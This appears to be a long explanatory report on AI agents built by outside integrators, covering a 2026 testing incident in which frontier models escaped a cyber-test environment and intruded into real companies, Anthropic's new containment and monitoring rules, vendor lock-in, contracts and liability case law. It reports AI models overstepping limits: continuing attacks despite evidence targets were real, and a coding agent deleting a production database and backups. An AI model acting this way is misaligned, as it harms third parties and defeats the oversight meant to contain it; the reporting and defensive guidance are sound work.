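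In September Anthropic revised that last judgement. It now thought that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their task recklessly. It conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. In Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 didn't meaningfully change its behaviour when given clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped on its own in the original incident, but it mostly continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript.

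This weakens Constantin's view that the episode is mainly about supplier management. The open connection let the models out, but what they did next depended on how each model had learned to behave. Irregular argues instead that the target in its main example was so poorly secured that most leading models could have got in, and that the incident reveals nothing notable about any one of them. Irregular may be right about the models' skill, but Anthropic's experiments found large differences in their willingness to continue.

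OpenAI attributed its incident to a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment and promised to review its own approach to outside testing. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google emphasised that Gemini had stopped in all three cases. It told the Guardian, whose report The Irish Times carried, that it hadn't seen a need for public disclosure because the model did no damage. By that reasoning, the company whose model got in decides whether to disclose the incident. A company will usually want to check for damage itself after a stranger's software has entered its systems, and Google says it made sure the three companies knew.

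In August Irregular attributed the clash of names to a human oversight and said it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's first disclosure. In November Lahav also blamed time pressure. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which leaves little time for checking, but testing whether a machine can reach the internet takes seconds.

Parts of Irregular's account are hard to reconcile with what its clients have published. Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario. Both could be right if one faulty setting affected several scenarios, but Irregular hasn't published enough detail to show whether that happened. Bloomberg noted in November that Lahav had disclosed few technical details and that his 11,000-word August post didn't address specifically what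 went wrong.

In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, published on 7 August in The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Martin (2026) reported that Irregular had declined to say whether the flaw had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular later said that it had by then told every affected laboratory, which includes Google. The public learned of Google's involvement six weeks after the article. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, and it says that it timed its August account to respect its clients' own disclosures. But another client or a possible victim who relied on its public statements that month would have had incomplete information.

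### Changes since the summer

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and restarted them after introducing new requirements. It had found that it was relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its earlier security work had overlooked tests run by third parties above all. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

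- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation. The only outside connection should be to the model, with the keys for it stored elsewhere.
- Have the model try to escape from the environment first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, since a model that can't complete a task is more likely to look for a way round it outside the permitted area.
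- State in the prompt which targets and actions are permitted.
- Monitor the model's actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it leaves the permitted area.

Most of these would suit a business agent that is being trialled, and the first needs no AI expertise. For its own tests, Anthropic also built a system that blocks an attempt to leave the environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic later tried its new blocking monitors on the recorded incidents, they reliably caught such behaviour.

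OpenAI plans to review how it agrees on the scope of tests, sets conditions for stopping them and receives notice of incidents. Irregular says it has disabled the affected test and will document each setup more clearly with its clients, recheck fictional names before every run and expand human review. It also promised a white paper on running such tests safely. OpenAI intends to keep working with Irregular. An industry executive cited by 凤凰网科技 says few firms have the skills for this work, so replacing Irregular might be difficult.

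METR's independent investigation could answer some of the questions the companies' own accounts leave open. Its agreement with Anthropic initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covered AI-assisted research and is separate from this investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

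Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was also getting access similar to an employee's for wider risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially independent of the company they assess. This is harder to establish for Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, because it builds Claude systems for large clients.

No lawsuit, fine or criminal charge over Irregular's tests seems to have become public by early November 2026. In August, none of Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta answered Martin's questions about whether the affected organisations were considering legal action or whether police had been in touch. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that a Google spokesperson said the company had notified authorities, but doesn't say which ones. A group of Republican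 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, but that request concerned the Hugging Face breach, according to Pardesi and Dey's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

The Next Web observes that a company's duty to report an incident begins only when the company knows about it. Anthropic did not know about the January incident for about seven months. A reporting duty that begins at discovery gives a company little reason to look harder for incidents, unless the rule also requires the company to monitor what its contractors run.

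## Contracts, in-house skill and exit

A company usually becomes dependent on its integrator through small choices that save time during the build. For example, an integrator's engineer building a refund agent for a retailer might turn a workshop remark into a rule in the agent's instructions, while a colleague tests the agent on sample claims kept in his own files. When they leave, the retailer has a working agent but can't explain why the rule exists or how the engineers checked that the agent works. A contract can entitle the retailer to those files, but the retailer also needs staff who can use them.

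### How a company comes to depend on its integrator

An agent's instructions contain business rules, but also wording that an engineer adjusted until one particular model followed it. IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier* explains why this makes agents harder to move than ordinary software. A conventional program gives the same output for the same input, so staff can check it against known results after a move. But two models, even from the same provider, may interpret the same instructions differently. Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester gives the example of a pricing agent that lowers a price after a change of model, so the company sells 10,000 items too cheaply. Kjell Carlsson of Gartner, another research firm, says companies aren't even sure what they need to migrate.

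Kimberly Bloomston of 6sense, which makes software for sales teams, told IT Brew that the hardest parts of an agent to replace include models with extra training for one purpose, the indexes the agent uses to search documents, instructions tailored to one model's quirks, and the test history. Her company keeps these to a minimum and tests each new agent in seven areas. With those tests, it can swap a model and see whether anything has got worse.

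A retailer should therefore want to own the test set at least as much as the code. It will need one even if it never changes integrators, because AI providers retire their models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) puts the cycle at roughly 12 months and says manual testing is too expensive to repeat that often. If only the integrator can test a replacement, the retailer has to hire it again about once a year to keep the agent running.

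Code can also tie the agent to the integrator. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) points out that developers define an agent in the terms of one toolkit, such as LangChain or AutoGen, and that an agent written in Python has to be rebuilt to run inside a Java system. A reviewer also struggles to see what the agent is allowed to do when the safety rules are scattered through such code. *GENESIS* (2026), a system of agents for research on mobile networks, avoids much of this by keeping roles and instructions in plain-text files. According to the paper, moving to another toolkit then mainly means connecting those files to it.

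Mayer Brown expects an integrator to prefer tools that it knows well, that it can support profitably and that suit its alliances with AI providers. Some of this helps the client, since engineers make fewer mistakes with familiar tools. Mayer Brown suggests letting the integrator choose freely among tools that meet criteria agreed in advance, and requiring the company's approval for anything else. The retailer could add a criterion that its own staff or a second firm can operate the tool.

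The integrator may also sell the monitoring tools. Thoughtworks notes that Anthropic announced its deployment venture and released features for checking agents' work against a client's criteria in the same week in May 2026. Thoughtworks argues that no vendor can credibly offer governance rules that advise against using its own product. But a vendor's monitoring tool can still be useful if the retailer decides what counts as an error and checks the results against its own payment ledger.

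### How hard it is to move

Executives who haven't tried to change AI suppliers may be too optimistic. Zapier, which sells software for connecting AI tools, surveyed 542 US executives in 2026, and 89% believed they could switch within a month. Of those who had tried, 58% said the attempt failed or took far more effort than expected. In IBM's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, a survey of 1,000 executives, 71% expected a switch to be difficult, and only 9% said they had an excellent understanding of their AI dependencies. Both companies sell remedies for lock-in and asked about AI vendors rather than integrators, so the figures are only a rough guide.

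Experiments on moving instructions between models give mixed results:

- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to a minimal core and found that most still worked on other models. Those from one small model, gemma-2-9b-it, scored 96.7% on average across five others.
- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that four models solved significantly more chess puzzles with prompts tuned for other models, but the benefit depended on the model receiving them.
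- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found mostly neutral or negative effects from prompts tuned for another model, with accuracy down 1.4% on average. The model's individual answers matched its usual ones in only 90.4% of cases.

None of these experiments involved an agent that spends money, but together they suggest that short, plain instructions often keep working after a move, while careful tuning may not. This fits Gualtieri's advice to keep prompts simple and precise. The last result also shows why an average can mislead. If a change altered one refund decision in ten, about 200 customers a day would get a different answer, even if overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

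Lock-in may also fade, at least for code. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents can do much of the work of a migration, such as matching data formats and testing connections, so lock-in that consists only of that labour disappears. SaaStr's *The wave of AI agent churn to come* uses a start-up's sales to argue that switching costs are lower for at least some agents, and that buyers already expect to reconsider their choice the following year. A coding agent may rewrite the retailer's connectors quickly, but it can't recover test cases that only the integrator has, or tell whether an odd rule in the instructions was deliberate.

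### Contract terms and the facts they depend on

Mayer Brown sets out the governance and exit rights that a company should settle with its integrator. The table applies the main ones to the refund agent and adds what must be technically true for each to be of any use. In some regulated industries, the law requires several of these terms.

| Term | What the retailer should get | What must be true in practice |
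|---|---|---|
| Suspension | A named role may halt the agent at any time | The person on duty has a login that stops refunds |
| Change of authority | The retailer may lower a limit at once, and the integrator may not raise one alone | The limit sits in a system that the retailer administers |
| Traces | Complete records in a usable format, for an agreed period | The agent writes them to the retailer's storage, with numbers that match the ledger |
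| Subcontractors | A list, a right to object and the same duties for each firm | Each firm has its own identity, which the retailer can block separately |
| Incident notice | Notice within a fixed number of hours | Something detects incidents, and its alerts also reach the retailer |
| Instructions and code | Current versions of everything that runs, with the test set | The retailer's staff can build a working agent from the files |
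| Transition help | Continued service and training for a successor | The engineers who know the agent are still available |
| Rights after termination | Licences and access to records for an agreed period | No component needs the integrator's servers, and the records still exist |

The suspension clause should also settle what happens to the integrator's pay. In one of Mayer Brown's examples, a company gains $100 a month for each second it cuts from a process and pays the integrator half of that. An integrator paid this way loses its bonus while the agent is off and may resist a suspension, so the retailer shouldn't have to prove a fault before stopping the agent. The integrator can fairly ask for relief from its targets during the suspension, unless its own error caused the suspension.

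A ban in the contract is weak protection if the agent has the access to break it. In late April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, said an AI coding agent had deleted its production database and all its volume-level backups without anyone's approval. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup and fill the gaps from e-mails and calendars. *Agentic AI contracts*, by the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers, responds with a contractual list of prohibited actions, tests to check that the agent refuses them, and written sign-off by a named person before an agent gets a new tool or permission. But the PocketOS agent reportedly broke operating rules it already had. A credential that couldn't delete anything, or a backup the agent couldn't reach, would have protected the data even if the agent broke its rules.

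Incident notice has a similar weakness, because the integrator can't report what it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's January intrusion, for example, went unnoticed for months. Subcontractors make notice slower, since the retailer usually has no contract with them and must wait for the integrator to pass on the news. More generally, Reid and colleagues note that a company loses the ability to act alone once several organisations govern parts of a system.

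Mayer Brown advises companies to negotiate exit rights at signing, when they have leverage, rather than after the integrator has become part of how they operate. The retailer needs a licence to keep using and altering the connectors that the integrator reuses elsewhere, because the retailer's own code may not work without them. It also needs the instructions and test results behind past decisions, since a customer may dispute a refund after the integrator has gone. *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, from the UK law firm Bristows, recommends a right to terminate without cause, so that a disappointed client can leave without proving a breach, and Carlsson warns against long AI contracts.

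Even a complete set of rights has no effect unless the company uses it. *Be Careful When Contracting Agentic AI to Mitigate Serious Risks*, from Today's General Counsel, says that audit clauses give a false sense of security unless the company assigns people to monitor and enforce them.

### When the loss exceeds the cap

A liability cap is the most that one party has to pay the other under a contract, however large the loss. Bristows reports that standard IT contracts often set it at 100% of annual fees. The possible loss depends on how much the agent can spend, so it can exceed a cap based on fees for the work of building the agent.

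In a hypothetical example, an integrator charges a retailer €300,000 a year, and the contract caps the integrator's liability at that amount. A faulty release makes the refund agent accept damaged-goods claims without checking them. The agent issues 2,000 refunds a day, and 40% of them are now wrong, averaging €90 each. The retailer takes ten days to notice.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
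| Wrong refunds | 800 a day × €90 × 10 days | €720,000 |
| Checking every refund | 20,000 × 5 minutes, at €30 an hour | €50,000 |
| Total loss | | €770,000 |
| Most the integrator must pay | 100% of annual fees | €300,000 |
| Left with the retailer | | €470,000 |

A higher limit for particular kinds of loss, which lawyers call a super cap, could close the gap. At three times the annual fees, it would be €900,000. Catching the fault after one day would help more. Refunds and checking would then cost about €77,000 in total, saving €693,000 without a lawsuit. The super cap would recover an extra €470,000 at most, and only if the retailer won its case.

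The retailer may well lose a claim against the integrator. Bristows points out that a liability cap matters only if the supplier is liable. Under the usual English-law standard of reasonable care and skill, the retailer must show that the integrator worked carelessly, and a wrong refund doesn't prove that. It must also show that the carelessness caused the agent's error, which is difficult with a system that may behave differently each time. Traces with version numbers and a saved copy of the faulty release would be the retailer's best evidence.

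The contract may exclude some losses regardless of the cap. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) lists lost profits, regulatory fines, lost data and damage to reputation among the harms that a faulty agent is likely to cause and that technology contracts typically exclude. The retailer can ask for a clause that counts wrongful payments and the cost of tracing them as recoverable losses, so the parties don't have to argue about it later.

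An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, usually from claims by outsiders. Traditional software indemnities mostly cover claims that the software infringes someone's intellectual property. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) proposes a broader version for suppliers that run an agent as a service. The contract would state what the agent may do and when it must ask a person, and the supplier would cover outsiders' claims when the agent exceeds those limits. The supplier wouldn't pay if the client had misconfigured the agent, supplied bad data or approved the action. The National Law Review says an indemnity should also cover the acts of the supplier's subcontractors.

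Such an indemnity could apply if the refund agent e-mailed one customer's address to another and the customer sued. It wouldn't cover the €720,000, because that is the retailer's own money and no outsider has made a claim. For that, the retailer needs separate warranties, which are promises about the agent's performance that the retailer can sue on directly. An indemnity also protects the retailer only as far as the integrator can pay. *AI insurance gap*, by the US law firm Honigman, reports that several major insurers have adopted exclusions for AI-related claims, so the retailer should ask to see the integrator's policy.

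### The integrator's case against open-ended guarantees

Mayer Brown proposes that the party with the right and practical ability to make a decision should bear more of the risk. If the retailer insists on a model that the integrator advised against, the integrator can ask for relief when that model fails. If the integrator chose the tools, designed the workflow and configured the agent, it should be responsible for failures to the extent that reasonable design and monitoring could have prevented them.

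Integrators argue, with some justification, that they control less than clients think. The agent's behaviour also depends on the client's data, unwritten rules, outages, and model changes at the AI provider. Suppose the integrator earns a 15% profit on its €300,000 annual fee, or €45,000. The agent's worst-case loss of €400,000 in one day would equal almost nine years of that profit. An integrator that accepted unlimited liability would have to charge much more, or might be unable to pay a claim.

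Lander & Rogers expect the market to settle on making suppliers liable for duties they can perform, such as regular monitoring, testing and backups. This has already happened in cybersecurity, where a supplier can't guarantee that nobody will break in but can promise to use multi-factor login. The contract could also set a measurable standard, such as Mayer Brown's example of 99% accuracy in processing invoices. A 99% target would still allow the refund agent 20 errors a day, so the retailer would also want a limit on their total value.

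These compromises seem fairer than a blanket guarantee, and they are easier to enforce because the retailer can show that a test didn't take place. But matching risk to control causes a problem for a retailer that keeps the four powers, because the integrator can blame its staff for whatever happens after they change a limit or edit an instruction. The contract should therefore say that halting the agent or reducing its authority never voids a warranty, and that other changes shift responsibility only for the harm they cause. A dated record of who changed what would then settle many arguments.

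### The minimum to keep in-house

The retailer needs one named owner for the agent, preferably the manager who already answers for refunds. She decides what the agent may do, approves changes and can stop it without asking the integrator or waiting for a committee. She has to understand the integrator's proposals well enough to reject one, but she doesn't have to write code. Mayer Brown similarly says that in contracts that pay for time spent, budget controls work only if the company has the knowledge and skill to use them.

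The retailer also needs at least two people who can operate the agent, and someone on every shift who can stop it. Staff quickly forget their launch training if the integrator then does all the work. The retailer could have its staff make the routine changes each month while the integrator watches, or have them run the agent without the integrator for one week each quarter.

Finally, the retailer should rehearse a handover while the integrator is still under contract and can fix what goes wrong:

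1. Suspend the integrator's access for the exercise and ask its engineers not to answer questions.
2. Have someone who didn't build the agent set it up from the delivered files, in an empty account connected to a test copy of the payment system.
3. Run old claims through it, including some that it should refuse, and compare the decisions with those of the live agent.
4. Lower its limit to €50, halt it halfway through a refund and reconstruct one refund from the traces.
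5. Record how long each step took and every point at which the team got stuck.

A missing password or an undocumented program does little harm if it is discovered at this stage. The retailer could hold back part of the fee until the rehearsal succeeds, which gives the integrator a reason to write usable documentation. It should repeat the rehearsal after major changes. If its own staff can't rebuild the agent, it can hire a second firm for the technical work. The second firm's success would show that another integrator could take over, but the retailer would still need its own people for emergencies.

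### Which decisions should stay inside

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, offer a theory of which work a company can safely hand to outsiders. They distinguish where someone starts and directs a task from the "accountability boundary", where someone must answer for the result. AI agents make it cheaper to pass tasks between firms, but evidence, review and sign-off don't automatically move with the task. A company should keep these if either checking the output is expensive or it can't shift responsibility to others through contracts, insurance or professional arrangements.

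The theory often leads to splitting a job in two. In purchasing, for example, an outside service can score suppliers for risk, because the buyer can compare the scores with the underlying data. Named people in the company still approve the suppliers. The retailer could likewise let an outside tool extract order numbers from customers' e-mails, where mistakes are easy to spot, but decide itself whether a customer with four broken kettles is committing fraud. An outside model can still assess the fraud claim, as long as the retailer holds the evidence and one of its employees decides.

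Hydari and Muzaffar also write that when a company hands over too much, business rules move from its official systems into agents' instructions, where they have no owner, version history or tests. They call the resulting burden rule debt, because somebody eventually has to find these rules, test them and reconcile them with company policy. An integrator's engineer might tell the refund agent to accept claims without a photo from anyone who has been a customer for more than two years. That instruction affects who gets a refund, but a new manager at the retailer may never learn that it exists. A simple register listing each rule, its owner and a test case would prevent most of this.

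The researchers support the theory with illustrations from law, auditing, medicine and other fields, which they say are not empirical tests. The theory is also less selective than it looks. The retailer generally can't pass its responsibility to customers on to the integrator, so almost every refund meets the second condition. The theory is therefore little help in deciding whether to hire an integrator at all, but it gives a sound reason to keep the rules, the approval queue and the records. The boundary can move as checking gets cheaper or insurers become willing to cover the risk, though the exclusions Honigman describes suggest that insurers are unwilling for now.

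### What small firms can afford

If the owner spends four hours a week on the agent, two operators spend two hours each, and all three take two days a year for the rehearsal, this minimum comes to about 450 hours over 50 working weeks. At five minutes per refund, the retailer's agent saves about 61,000 hours of staff time a year, so looking after it takes less than 1% of the time saved. A shop with 40 refunds a day saves only about 1,200 hours. The same minimum would use up more than a third of that, and the shop would still have to pay the integrator.

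Small firms also have less bargaining power. Clifford Chance acknowledges that better terms may not be available for off-the-shelf tools and advises companies with limited contractual protection to restrict what their agents can do. A small developer may be more flexible, but Lander & Rogers warns that such a developer probably can't pass obligations on to the large AI providers it relies on. If a vendor refuses to cover inaccurate outputs, the National Law Review suggests asking instead for help detecting them or for human review.

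Limiting the agent's authority is the small shop's cheapest protection. With a limit of €50 per refund and €500 per day, both set in the payment company's own system, the shop can lose at most €500 a day in wrong refunds. It then needs only an owner who checks the ledger each morning, one other person who can block the agent, and a written procedure for going back to manual refunds. Handling forty refunds a day by hand takes a little over three hours, so the shop can manage without the agent while it looks for another supplier. If the shop can't keep up that oversight, or the payment system can't enforce such limits, it would be safer to have the agent draft refunds and a person send them.

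## Why hiring an integrator does not transfer responsibility

A retailer whose agent wrongly refuses a refund may feel that the complaint belongs with the integrator, whose engineer wrote the rule that the agent applied. The customer can usually hold the retailer to its duty all the same. The argument goes like this:

1. The retailer owes duties to people outside the project. It owes customers what it promised them, employees a safe place to work, and strangers reasonable care not to injure them.
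2. The contract with the integrator binds only the two firms that signed it. The customer never agreed to it and probably doesn't know that it exists. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit makes the same point about vendor contracts for AI agents, which bind neither consumers nor regulators.
3. A company can have someone else perform its duty, but it can't end the duty without the consent of the person to whom it owes it.
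4. The retailer can therefore hand over the work and try to recover its losses from the integrator, but it can't use their contract to cancel what it owes the customer.

Lord Blackburn, an English judge, said in 1881 that someone with a legal duty may hire a contractor to perform it and demand an indemnity in case the contractor fails, but "cannot thereby relieve himself from liability to those injured".

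The weak point is the first premise, which doesn't specify what each duty requires. If the retailer owes a customer €60 and hires a firm to pay her, it still owes the money until she receives it. But if it owes a stranger only reasonable care in its own conduct, choosing a competent integrator may be all the law requires. The answers below come from common-law countries, where judges develop much of this law case by case. Other legal systems may divide these duties differently.

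### Liability, accountability, blame and recourse

People who argue about who is responsible for an agent often mean different things.

| Meaning | Who can demand it | What it leads to | What the integrator contract can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | The injured person, through a court | Compensation, or performance of a promise | Nothing between the company and that person |
| Accountability to a regulator | The authority that supervises the company | Explanations, orders or fines | Not the duty itself, though it can secure the records the company needs |
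| Moral responsibility | Anyone whom the agent affected | Blame, an apology, an effort to put things right | Little, though it shows who agreed to do what |
| Recourse | The company, against the integrator | Repayment of some or all of the company's loss | Nearly everything |

A company often has recourse against its integrator but is still liable to the customer, so a manager who says "the integrator is responsible" is only partly right. The retailer has to answer the customer now, while it may wait years for money from the integrator and get none if the integrator is insolvent. A company can also owe compensation when nobody who works there did anything wrong.

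### The rule on independent contractors

Under the common law, an employer must pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. This rule, called vicarious liability, has never covered the negligence of a truly independent contractor, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). An integrator that runs its own business, chooses its own methods and serves many clients looks like an independent contractor, so this limit seems to contradict the argument that responsibility stays with the company.

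A company is not always legally liable for what its integrator does. Suppose an integrator's engineer makes a careless mistake in the refund agent's e-mail connector, and the agent corrupts the files of a dentist who has never bought anything from the retailer. If the retailer chose the integrator sensibly and had no reason to suspect the fault, it has a real defence, and the dentist may have to sue the integrator.

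The rule protects a retailer much less against claims by its customers. According to the UK Supreme Court, someone who contracts to do work carefully normally promises that whoever does the work will be careful. A customer who sues on that promise doesn't need vicarious liability, because the retailer broke its own promise.

The rule also concerns the contractor's carelessness, and a company remains liable for running its own business carelessly. If the retailer's staff run the agent every day, a court could easily regard the refunds as the retailer's own activity and the agent as its tool. The retailer would have a better argument if the integrator operated the agent under primary support. This is an inference from general principles, and *Woodland* did not involve software.

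The UK Supreme Court notes that recent decisions extend vicarious liability to relationships similar enough to employment. An engineer who spends a year at the retailer's office and takes daily instructions from its managers may be harder to call independent than a firm that delivers finished software.

### When the company was careless itself

The independent-contractor rule doesn't protect a company from its own negligence, such as carelessness in choosing the contractor. Frankfurt Kurnit expects US courts to ask whether a company took reasonable care in selecting the AI vendor, testing the agent, monitoring its outputs, keeping human oversight and responding to incidents. It also expects the standard to rise as good practice becomes established, so an arrangement that looks reasonable today may later count as negligent.

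Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that companies can no longer call an agent's unexpected behaviour unforeseeable, because published incidents have shown that agents exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions. A harm is legally foreseeable if its kind is foreseeable, even if the company couldn't foresee exactly how it would happen. The paper concludes that a responsible director couldn't approve such an agent without measures that limit its authority and let the company revoke it.

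Blycha and colleagues promote their own system for registering agents and attaching legal rules to them, so they have reason to stress the danger. Their point about foreseeability is still conventional, and it creates another problem for a retailer that has lost operational control. If the retailer learned in the evening that the agent was harming people and couldn't stop it until the integrator's office opened, an injured person could blame the retailer for the delay, whoever wrote the code. A dated record of a successful shutdown test would help the retailer show that it took care.

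How far courts will go is uncertain. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether the law should hold whoever deploys an agent strictly liable, meaning liable even if they weren't careless. Frankfurt Kurnit calls responsibility for agents unsettled in the United States.

### Duties that stay with the company

*Woodland* (also cited as *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association*) concerned a ten-year-old girl who suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson in Basildon, England, in July 2000. The council responsible for her school had hired an independent contractor, who supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. The girl's lawyers argued that the council owed her a non-delegable duty, meaning that it could have someone else perform the duty but would remain liable for any failure to perform it. Two lower courts rejected this argument before trial, but the UK Supreme Court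 accepted it and returned the case to the High Court to establish the facts.

Lord Sumption, who wrote the main judgment, recognised two groups of non-delegable duties. One covers unusually hazardous work and dangers in public places. The other rests on an existing relationship between the two sides and has five features:

- The injured person is especially vulnerable or dependent, like a child, a patient or a resident of a care home.
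- The relationship puts that person in the defendant's care, and the defendant has a positive duty to protect them.
- The person has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or hires someone.
- The defendant has handed over a function that is an integral part of its duty, together with the care of the person that goes with it.
- The contractor was negligent in performing that function, and not merely in some side matter.

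A customer waiting for a €60 refund has no say in who builds the refund agent, but she isn't in the retailer's care, so this kind of duty probably doesn't cover her. A care home that hires an integrator to build and run an agent that schedules residents' medicines would come much closer to owing this duty. A court would still have to decide whether the integrator was carrying out the home's care of its residents or only supplying it with a tool.

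Employees have stronger protection than customers here. In a 1938 case about a Scottish coal company, the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held that an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is personal to the employer. Lord Macmillan said that an owner without the technical qualifications must perform the duty through someone who has them, and remains responsible however competent that person is. The House of Lords later applied this to independent contractors. The retailer's lack of technical knowledge is a good reason to have an integrator build an agent that sets the pace of its warehouse machinery, but it is not a defence if a worker is hurt.

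A company may also owe less than it first appears. The UK Supreme Court approved an earlier decision that a council wasn't liable for a negligent taxi firm that drove children to school, because the council's duty was only to arrange and pay for the transport. Similarly, a website that only introduces buyers to independent sellers might owe buyers less than a retailer that sells to them directly. Lord Sumption stressed that duties that can't be delegated are exceptional, since negligence law normally depends on personal fault, and he wanted to keep the exception limited.

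Lord Sumption rejected an earlier judge's suggestion that a non-delegable duty requires control of the place where the injury happens. He wrote that the defendant is liable "in spite of the fact that he may have none". In an Australian case he discusses, the national government was liable for an injury at a school even though a state government ran the school and the national government couldn't direct the teachers. Where such a duty exists, a company that has lost operational control of its agent is still liable for harm it can no longer prevent.

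### Promises made after the company withdrew permission

Lawyers use the word "agent" for someone who acts on behalf of another, whom they call the principal. An integrator can be an agent in this sense. Frankfurt Kurnit expects that courts won't treat an AI agent as a legal person and will ask instead whether the company that deployed it authorised what it did. The firm relies on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, which separates three ways in which an act can bind the principal:

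- Actual authority comes from what the principal has told the agent, or from how the two have worked together. For software, settings and permissions can be evidence of it.
- Apparent authority comes from what the principal has shown outsiders. It exists if an outsider reasonably believes, because of the principal's conduct, that the agent has permission.
- Ratification happens afterwards, when the principal knowingly accepts the benefit of an act that it hadn't authorised.

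Apparent authority depends on what outsiders have reason to believe, so an internal decision they never hear about doesn't end it. In the disputed kettle refund described earlier, the customer had no way of knowing that the agent's limit was already below the €60 it promised her, so she could argue that the promise still bound the retailer. If the agent had promised her €6,000 for a broken kettle, her case would have been much weaker, because few people would reasonably believe such a promise.

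Integrators can have apparent authority too. Suppose an integrator's project manager has ordered extra cloud storage for the retailer for a year, and the retailer has paid every invoice. If the retailer ends the contract and closes her accounts but doesn't tell the storage company, it may have to pay for any further order she places. The revocation procedure therefore needs a legal step alongside the technical ones. The retailer should tell every supplier the integrator dealt with on its behalf, in writing, the date the integrator's authority ends, and take down any page that presents the integrator as its representative. It should also cancel unauthorised orders as soon as it finds them, because keeping and using the storage could amount to ratification.

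### What the tribunal decided about Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is often cited in discussions of companies' liability for AI. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot said that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page which said that the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week of the first booking. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but didn't settle the claim.

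The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation and found all five elements of that claim: a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of care in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The reliance was reasonable because customers shouldn't have to check one part of a company's website against another. The loss was C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

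Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. California has since passed a statute that bars defendants from using a similar defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

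The Air Canada decision mentions no outside builder, and the airline told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, so the tribunal didn't consider what would happen if an airline blamed an integrator. That excuse would probably fail under the tribunal's reasoning about the website, which doesn't depend on who wrote the software. But the tribunal also had to find that Air Canada itself hadn't taken reasonable care, and it explained that finding only briefly. An airline with records of careful selection, testing and monitoring could have contested the finding, though it would probably still have had to honour any terms in its contract with the passenger.

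The decision has little weight as precedent. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it low-level, with a rather superficial analysis. Neither side seems to have had an outside lawyer, since Moffatt appeared without one and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, so a better-prepared company might do better on similar facts. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. For a company with an outside integrator, the decision is mainly useful as an example of a tribunal applying ordinary consumer law to a chatbot, with no special rule for AI.

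### Workday and the supplier's own liability

A supplier may also be liable to outsiders. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used recruitment software from Workday, and all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

US employment discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Seyfarth, a law firm, notes that she dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency. The claims of intentional discrimination also failed, which left claims that Workday's software disadvantaged some groups in practice.

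According to Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, Lin asked both sides before ruling whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a service that rejected every graduate of historically Black colleges. The employers might not know what the software was doing, so if vendors weren't liable, the rejected graduates might have nobody to sue for the intentional act.

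A legal agent must be subject to the principal's control. Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent*, a 2026 essay in the Stanford Law Review, that a right to control is enough, even if the principal never exercises it. Employers can't see how Workday's software scores people, but they can end the contract, disable or reconfigure features, audit the results and override individual decisions. Labeling the vendor an independent contractor in the contract doesn't settle whether it is the employer's agent.

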